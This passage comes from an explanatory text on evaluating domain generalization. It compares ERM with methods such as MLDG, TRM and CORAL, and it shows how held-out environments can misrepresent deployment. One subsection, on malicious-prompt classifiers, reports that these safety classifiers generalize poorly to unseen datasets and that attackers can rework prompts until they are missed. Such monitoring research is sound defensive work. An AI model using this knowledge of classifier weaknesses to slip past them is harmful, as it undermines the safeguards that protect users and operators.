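No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three rules for selecting settings. The best method was either CORAL or MMD, depending on the rule, and its lead over ERM was between 0.2 and 0.9 points. MLDG was slightly worse than ERM under one rule and slightly better under the other two.

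MLDG's lead with leave-one-environment-out is also less meaningful than it looks. About four fifths of it comes from Colored MNIST, where MLDG scored 36.9 per cent and ERM 34.2 per cent, both worse than random guessing.

Small differences on individual datasets were more consistent. MLDG beat ERM on DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, by 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 points under the three rules. On PACS it was worse by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The comparisons under the three rules reuse many of the same trained networks, so they are not independent. Still, the average difference of about zero may combine a small gain in accuracy on some problems with a small loss on others.

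More environments did not give MLDG a larger advantage over ERM in the experiment by Wang, Wu and Zhang on coloured digits.

### Comparing like with like

Each gain in the next table compares a method with ERM in the same study, with the same dataset, network and selection rule. All scores are percentages except those for HIV, which are AUCs multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Network | Selection rule | Tested by | ERM | Gain of MLDG | Gain of regret or transfer methods |
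|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Graph network | Separate environment | Jin and colleagues | 61.4 | +2.5 | RGM +3.0, SRGM +12.1 |
| Protein folds | Pretrained transformer | Separate environment | Jin and colleagues | 20.9 | +1.1 | RGM +2.5, SRGM +2.9 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | Training environments | Xu and Jaakkola | 74.1 | +2.3 | TRM +3.4 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | Test environment | Xu and Jaakkola | 77.1 | +2.1 | TRM +2.7 |
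| PACS | ResNet-50 | Training environments | Xu and Jaakkola | 80.0 | +2.7 | TRM +2.9 |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | Training environments | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.7 | −0.9 | |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | Leave one out | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 83.3 | −0.9 | |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | Test environment | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 87.1 | −0.3 | |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | Training environments | Xu and Jaakkola | 56.8 | +1.4 | TRM +2.9 |
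| Office-Home | ResNet-50 | Training environments | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 67.5 | +0.7 | |

The most informative comparison is between the two rows for PACS with ResNet-50 and training-environment validation. MLDG beat ERM by 2.7 points in the first study but trailed it by 0.9 in the second. MLDG's score rose by 2.1 points between the studies, from 82.7 to 84.8 per cent, but it lost its advantage because ERM's rose by 5.7 points, from 80.0 to 85.7.

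The difference in tuning is a likely reason. Xu and Jaakkola fixed the learning rate for all methods on PACS and searched only over settings specific to each method. They tried four weights for TRM's matching term and four for MLDG's penalty, but ERM has no such setting, so they didn't tune it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random settings for every method, including ERM. They also cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images at random, and sometimes turned them grey. These colour changes imitate part of the difference between photographs and sketches, so augmentation could supply some of the robustness that MLDG would otherwise have added.

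With tuning and augmentation, ERM scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 82.9 for TRM on the same network. TRM might also improve with the same tuning and augmentation, so this does not show that ERM is the better method. It does show that tuning an untuned ERM model could raise its score by more than TRM gained over ERM in the original tests.

The next table compares the size of these effects on PACS.

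| Change | What stays the same | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From ERM to TRM | ResNet-50, Xu and Jaakkola's training set-up | +2.9 |
| From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | ERM, the same set-up | +5.9 |
| From that set-up to DomainBed's | ERM, ResNet-50 | +5.7 |
| From training-environment validation to test-environment selection | ERM, ResNet-18, Xu and Jaakkola's set-up | +3.0 |

The last row is surprising, since ERM had no settings to choose between. The gain presumably comes from choosing when to stop training. If so, accuracy in an unseen environment can differ about as much between two points in one training run as between ERM and TRM. That would also explain the appeal of weight averaging, which makes the final model depend less on any single stopping point.

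Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a similar effect when they compared their ERM results with the best published scores of the time. Their scores were 0.8 to 2.0 points higher on all four datasets compared. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for rotated digits, more training data. They add that their result does not refute the earlier work, since some of the rival methods might also benefit from these changes.

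### Networks, pretraining and ensembles

The type of network can matter as much as its size. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared a ResNet-50 (25.6 million parameters) with a vision transformer (21.8 million), which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. On DomainNet, Office-Home and VLCS, the transformer trained with plain ERM was more accurate than the ResNet-50 trained with leading specialised methods, including SWAD. The two networks were about equally accurate in familiar environments, so the transformer's advantage was specific to new ones.

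Li and colleagues' proposed explanation is that transformers tend to rely more on shape, while convolutional networks such as ResNets rely more on texture. A drawing of an elephant keeps the trunk and the large ears but not the grey skin, so a network that uses shape has an advantage when the environments are different styles of image. The same argument would favour the ResNet on a task where texture is stable and shape varies.

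They also prove a version of this claim. Suppose one rule links the features to the label in both the training and test environments, and another works only in training. ERM generalises to the test environment if the network's structure makes the first rule easy enough to learn from the available examples, and fails if it makes the second easy enough instead. The theorem assumes that the training data cover all the feature values that occur in the test environment, so it does not apply to the hospital scanner that adds 10 to every value.

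Based on this analysis, Li and colleagues designed a transformer in which some layers contain several small expert networks, with a gate that sends each image patch to only a few of them. They tested it on eight datasets with DomainBed. Trained with plain ERM, it had the best results on seven datasets with training-environment validation and on all eight with leave-one-environment-out validation. Adding specialised training methods improved it further, so the training method still matters with a better network.

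Pretraining can also affect a comparison between networks. Two networks with the same number of parameters may have learned from different images, or by different procedures, before training on PACS. To isolate the effect of the training method, a study has to start every method from the same pretrained network, as Jin and colleagues did for proteins and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did for photographs.

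Pretraining also helps in antibody drug design, where a team uses a model to decide which antibodies to make, tests them in the laboratory and retrains the model on the results. Each cycle is a new environment because the team changes its designs or experiments based on what it learned in the previous one. *Antibody DomainBed* (2024) uses five such cycles to test models that classify how stably an antibody binds to its target. Foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) and ensembling (combining the predictions of several models) both improved predictions in unseen cycles. Both can be used with ERM and need no environment labels, so a new method for this problem should have to beat them.

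The scores from 2020 to 2022 come from networks that are now old, but Yeom and colleagues found similar results in their 2026 comparison. MLDG was slightly worse than ERM on average and slightly better in the worst environment, and holding out environments accounted for only a small part of RC-Align's gain.

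## When does a held-out environment misrepresent deployment?

Leave-one-environment-out assumes that a new environment will differ from the training environments in roughly the way they differ from one another (see the first section). If it differs more, the held-out score is usually too optimistic. The score can also mislead when the environments overlap, when they were constructed by an algorithm, or when the model has already been trained on data from the held-out environment or its developers have already seen that data.

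### Deployment outside the range of the training environments

In the example with environment means of 0, 1 and 5, the held-out regret was lowest for the environment in the middle. If the next environment has a mean of 8, the deployed model's prediction of 2 has a regret of 36, which is higher than any of the held-out regrets.

In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in images. They compared ten DomainBed methods on handwritten digits at six rotations from 0 to 75 degrees, holding out one rotation at a time. Most methods did well when the held-out rotation was from 15 to 60 degrees, but all did poorly at 0 and 75. An average over the six scores therefore combines four tests of interpolation with two of extrapolation. If the deployed model will see digits at 90 degrees, the score at 75 is the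 most relevant, because in both cases the nearest training images are 15 degrees away. For digits at 120 degrees, even that score is probably too high.

More data from the same environments may not help. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell birds from cats in images that were upright or rotated by 60 degrees. As the training set grew, the error on images rotated by 30 degrees fell, but the error on images with large rotations did not fall steadily and sometimes rose. Strong blur had a similar effect. When they trained on images from one collection and tested on similar images from another, the error did fall steadily, so a change of source does not in itself stop more data from helping.

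Zhang and colleagues explain these results with a bound based on the convex hull of the training environments, which is the set of all their mixtures. Let $\sum_i\alpha_iP_i$ be the mixture closest to the new environment, $\delta$ its distance from that environment, and $\varepsilon$ the largest distance between any two mixtures. The distance between two environments is large if some yes-or-no rule, built from the models in the class, gives "yes" much more often in one than in the other. With $\lambda$ for the difference in how the environments label the same inputs, the bound is

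$$R^{\text{new}}(f)\le\sum_i\alpha_iR^i(f)+\lambda+\begin{cases}2\varepsilon & \text{inside the hull,}\\ \delta+\varepsilon & \text{outside it.}\end{cases}$$

Outside the hull, the bound grows with $\delta$, and more examples from the training environments do not reduce $\delta$. But the bound is too loose to predict an error rate. A flexible network can distinguish upright from rotated images almost perfectly, so $\varepsilon$ is close to its maximum and both versions of the bound exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. For a true mixture, labels included, the earlier argument about mixtures makes even the $2\varepsilon$ term unnecessary.

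The networks improved on images at 30 degrees, even though no mixture of images at 0 and 60 degrees contains an image at 30 degrees. Improvement seems to depend on whether the new value of some underlying quantity, here the angle, lies between values that the network has seen, which is not quite the same as lying within the hull.

If held-out error rises towards one end of a measurable attribute, such as patient age or molecular weight, the held-out environment may misrepresent deployment. Researchers can address this by holding out the end closest to deployment, as Jin and colleagues did when they trained on light molecules and tested on heavy ones. If deployment lies beyond the range of the available environments, only data from beyond that range can show how the model will perform.

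### A current case: classifiers of malicious prompts

Companies use classifiers to detect prompts that try to misuse a language model or hijack an agent built on one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests how well such classifiers work on prompts from a new source. The study uses 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47 per cent of them malicious. Each dataset is an environment, except that Fomin merges two that are nearly alike, which leaves 17 environments. The classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activations as it reads the prompt. The table compares the AUC from standard shuffled cross-validation with the AUC from leaving out one dataset at a time.

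| Language model | Shuffled | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, a harmless prompt ranks above a malicious one in 0.4 per cent of pairs with shuffling and 8.8 per cent with a dataset left out. The official test sets did not reveal this problem because their prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the AUC on them was 0.997.

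One likely cause is that the classifier can identify the dataset, much as the pneumonia network could identify the hospital. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. We calculate from the published counts that guessing the majority label of each prompt's dataset would be right 90 per cent of the time, and that ranking prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset would give an AUC of 0.97. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 89 per cent accuracy.

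This cannot be the whole explanation, because in five datasets that contain a real mixture of both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out. Fomin also looked for features whose weight in the classifier depends on a single dataset, and found that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. But removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

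None of seven standard remedies, including DANN and several ways of reweighting the data, closed the gap. They changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on one held-out dataset by 21.4 points but lowered it on another by 34.4, so these directions also seem to contain information about whether a prompt is malicious.

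The score of 0.912 is a much better estimate than 0.996, but it may be too low because Fomin pools predictions from 17 different classifiers into one AUC, which can cause the downward bias described in the section on accuracy. Weighting the two labels equally in training, as Fomin does, should reduce this bias but does not guarantee that all the classifiers are on the same scale. The usual remedy is to compute an AUC within each dataset, but this is impossible for the 11 datasets that have only one label.

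In deployment, the classifier could also do worse than 0.912. Attackers can change their prompts until the classifier misses them, and Fomin stresses that leaving out a dataset does not measure this. Malicious prompts are also likely to make up much less than 47 per cent of the total. With the standard threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 6.8 per cent of harmless prompts from held-out datasets. At that rate, if 10 prompts in 10,000 are malicious and the classifier detects seven of them, it will also raise about 680 false alarms.

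The average also hides large differences. With Llama, accuracy on the held-out dataset ranged from 42.8 to 99.6 per cent. On one dataset of attacks on agents, accuracy was 98.9 per cent with Llama and zero with the smallest Qwen model. A company that wants to predict how its classifier will do on its users' prompts should therefore look at the spread of the 17 scores as well as their average.

### Environments at the wrong level

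Someone who holds out datasets assumes that deployment will bring a new dataset of a familiar kind. If deployment will bring a new kind of prompt, whole categories are the right environments to hold out. Fomin compared the two choices.

| Category of the test prompts | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get around safety rules) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
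| Instructions hidden in other text | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The drop for harmful requests is large because the category contains two datasets with similar prompts, so when only one is left out, the classifier can still learn from the other. But accuracy on one dataset of hidden instructions rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were left out too, so a wider gap between training and test data does not always make the test harder.

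The same choice arises in other fields. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) holds out single chemical elements, whole rows and columns of the periodic table, and types of crystal structure. A model that predicts well for one missing element may have learned from other elements in the same column. The test still represents deployment if those elements will also be in the training data then.

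Near-duplicates of training examples can make a held-out environment easier than deployment. Suppose a fifth of the held-out examples have a near-duplicate in the training data and the model gets all of those right. If its accuracy on the rest is 80 per cent, the score is 84 per cent. In general, if a share $d$ of the examples have near-duplicates and the model gets them all right, the measured error is $1-d$ times the error on new examples. Near-duplicates can arise when two hospitals treat the same patient, or when two molecules differ only by one atom in their scaffolds.

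Fomin found that 10.5 per cent of prompts were exact duplicates across the datasets, all of them harmless. Holding out a dataset does not eliminate this leakage, although the paper suggests it does, because a prompt that occurs in two datasets still has a copy in training. The duplicates may therefore have raised held-out accuracy on harmless prompts, and removing them could widen the gap between held-out and shuffled cross-validation accuracy, as Fomin also expects.

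Scores are noisy when the groups are too small. With 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 9 points. For a scaffold with a single molecule, the score is either 0 or 100 per cent. Even in the prompt study, one dataset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so the 2.5-point drop in accuracy on it could easily be chance.

Before training anything, a team can check for both problems by counting the examples in each group and finding the most similar training example for every held-out one. If many pairs are nearly identical, the team can fix this by merging the groups they connect and holding out the merged groups. The average is then less certain because it covers fewer environments, but treating near-identical groups as separate environments would only hide that uncertainty.

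### Environments that an algorithm has inferred

Many datasets do not record where each example came from, but one can try to infer environments from the data. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) introduces cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which does this by looking for examples that a network gets wrong when it relies on an easy but unreliable cue.

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each.
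2. During training, predict every example with the network that does not train on it. Let $p$ be the probability of the class it considers most likely.
3. If that class differs from the example's label, replace the label with it, with probability $(p-1/C)\cdot C/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes and $p=0.9$, this probability is 80 per cent.
4. After training, go back to the original labels. Put every example that either network gets wrong into one environment and all the others into a second.

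Step 3 makes the networks rely increasingly on the easy cue. Suppose 95 per cent of the waterbirds and landbirds in a set of photographs appear in front of their usual habitat. When one network confidently predicts "landbird" for a waterbird on land, XRM changes the label to "landbird", and the other network learns from that label to classify by background. Eventually both networks classify by background alone, and the birds in an unusual habitat form a separate environment.

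These environments work well for training. Pezeshki and colleagues used them with Group DRO on seven datasets and measured accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. This accuracy averaged 77.3 per cent with XRM's environments, 70.8 with environments that people had labelled and 62.5 with class labels only. The advantage over human labels comes entirely from a version of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, accuracy averaged 80.9 per cent with human labels and 78.6 with XRM's environments. On five DomainBed datasets, CORAL was about as accurate with XRM's environments as with the real ones, except on DomainNet, where it was 6.1 points less accurate with XRM's.

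However, a held-out test on these environments no longer estimates performance in a new place. In an ideal version of the bird example, the background matches the bird in every photograph in one environment and in none in the other. A model trained on either environment can judge by background alone, and would then misclassify every photograph in the other. The leave-one-environment-out accuracy would be zero, although a model trained on the first environment would correctly classify 95 per cent of new photographs from the same source. The low score shows that the model depends on background, but it does not predict accuracy at any actual site.

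The guarantees from earlier sections do not apply either, because XRM selects the two environments to differ in difficulty rather than drawing them at random from an environment distribution. The mistakes may also include mislabelled examples, on which no model should be expected to do well.

XRM also assumes that the easy cue is the unreliable one. Pezeshki and colleagues construct pairs of coloured-digit tasks with identical pooled training data. In one task of each pair, shape remains a reliable guide to the label at deployment, and in the other, colour does. No algorithm can determine from the pooled data which task the data come from. Other ways of inferring environments also need assumptions. In *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Li, Khoee and Yu (2025) group images by feature similarity, which would suit a change in visual style but could miss a change in how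 the same features relate to the label.

If nobody can say what an inferred environment corresponds to in the world, its held-out score is best treated as a stress test. To estimate performance at deployment, a team needs at least a few examples from a source it can identify, and it should not use them to infer environments or to train the model.

### Environments that the model met in pretraining

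Most image models now start from a network pretrained on huge numbers of web images. If a benchmark holds out all its sketches, the model isn't fine-tuned on sketches, but its pretraining data probably included millions of them.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters for CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions. They built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and used it to select 57 million photographs from a large web collection. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these photographs and, separately, on sets of the same size that included renditions. The table gives accuracy after the researchers removed renditions from the photograph test sets and photographs from the rendition test sets.

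| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The ratio was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs would not close the gap. CLIP still generalised to some extent, since an accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above chance for tests with hundreds of classes.

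The experiment also shows that removing duplicates is not enough to hold out an environment. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. But more than 10 million renditions remained in the data, and although these were different pictures from those in the test sets, they came from the same kind of environment.

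In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied how pretraining affects benchmark scores. They measured how closely a pretrained CLIP model matched each image in five DomainBed datasets to the name of its correct class. They called an image aligned if the match exceeded a threshold, then compared methods on aligned images and on the rest.

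| Training on the benchmark | Aligned images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row serves as an oracle. Its accuracy is also lower on the other images, so part of the difference between the columns arises because those images are harder. But CLIPood's regret against this oracle is 18.7 points on the other images, compared with 6.3 on aligned ones.

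Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the network learned in pretraining. The first two rows support this, since ordinary training on the benchmark made the pretrained network less accurate. But CLIPood beats ERM by 13.6 points on aligned images and by 10.1 on the others, so its advantage is not limited to images that the pretrained network already matched well to their labels. Alignment is also an indirect measure of exposure during pretraining. An image may match its label poorly because its environment was rare in pretraining, or because the object is small or the label is wrong. When the researchers instead measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a pretraining collection, that similarity predicted accuracy only weakly.

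Retraining CLIP without a given environment is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make it forget one instead (*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*). They trained it until its features for DomainNet images resembled those for random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Compared with a model given only the captioned-image training, the resulting model had an average accuracy 9.1 points lower over DomainNet's six styles and 4.2 points lower over 33 other datasets. The drop on the other datasets means the procedure also damaged abilities it was meant to preserve, so only part of the 9.1 points can be due to forgetting DomainNet in particular.

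Exposure can also change how methods rank. *DomainBed* studies usually start from a network trained to classify labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* finds a rank correlation of only 0.26 between the resulting ranking of methods and the ranking after training from scratch. The correlation was about 0.6 when training started from networks that had learned from images without labels. SWAD came first in all the rankings, but one method that had ranked third fell to eighth with one of the networks trained without labels.

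Pretraining exposure to the held-out environment makes the estimate wrong for some deployment environments but not others. If a shop will use the model on product sketches, and such sketches are common on the web, the held-out score is relevant even though the network has seen many of them. If the model will be used on images from a new type of medical scanner, the score is probably too high. A simple check is to test the pretrained network on the held-out environment before any fine-tuning. If it does about as well as the finished model, the score is weak evidence of what the model learned from the training environments. A team can then test on private data, or on data from after the pretraining collection ended, as long as the data also comes from a kind of environment that is rare on the web.

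### Held-out environments that developers consult repeatedly

Each time developers change a model in response to its score on a held-out environment, they fit it slightly to that environment. This inflates the score in the same way as reporting the best of 20 settings. If 20 versions of a model are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will on average be 1.9 points above the true accuracy. With 100 versions, it will be 2.5 points above.

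The same problem affects whole fields. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers see results from the supposedly unseen environment many times. PACS has had the same four environments since 2017, and part of a new method's lead may come from years of choices that happened to suit those environments. The prompt study has a small version of the problem, because for each language model except Llama, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by the same held-out accuracy that the study reports.

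*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measures how much developers could gain by choosing settings on the test environment instead of by validation on the training environments. On two image collections with six environments each, the gain was 0.07 to 1.26 points. When one setting had to serve three test environments at once, the gain shrank by 35 to 79 per cent, because a setting that suits one environment by chance seldom suits all three. Part of the gain may be real in the environment used to choose the setting, but there is no reason to expect it in a new environment.

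Using more test environments reduces the optimism but does not remove it. To remove it, a team has to set aside a final environment before development begins, use the others to make all its choices, including the choice of method, and test the finished model on the final environment once. If the result is disappointing and the team changes the model, that environment has become part of development, and the team needs a new one to test the next version.

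If a team with four hospitals reserves one for a final test, it has only three on which to develop its model. The final score also comes from a single hospital, so a disappointing result could mean that the earlier estimate was optimistic or that the hospital was difficult. The team can get an untouched environment without giving up a hospital by using the next hospital that wants the model. It can record its predicted error rate, then compare it with the unchanged model's error rate on a labelled sample from that hospital before anyone relies on the model. After several hospitals, the team will know how far its held-out estimates tend to be from the true error rates.
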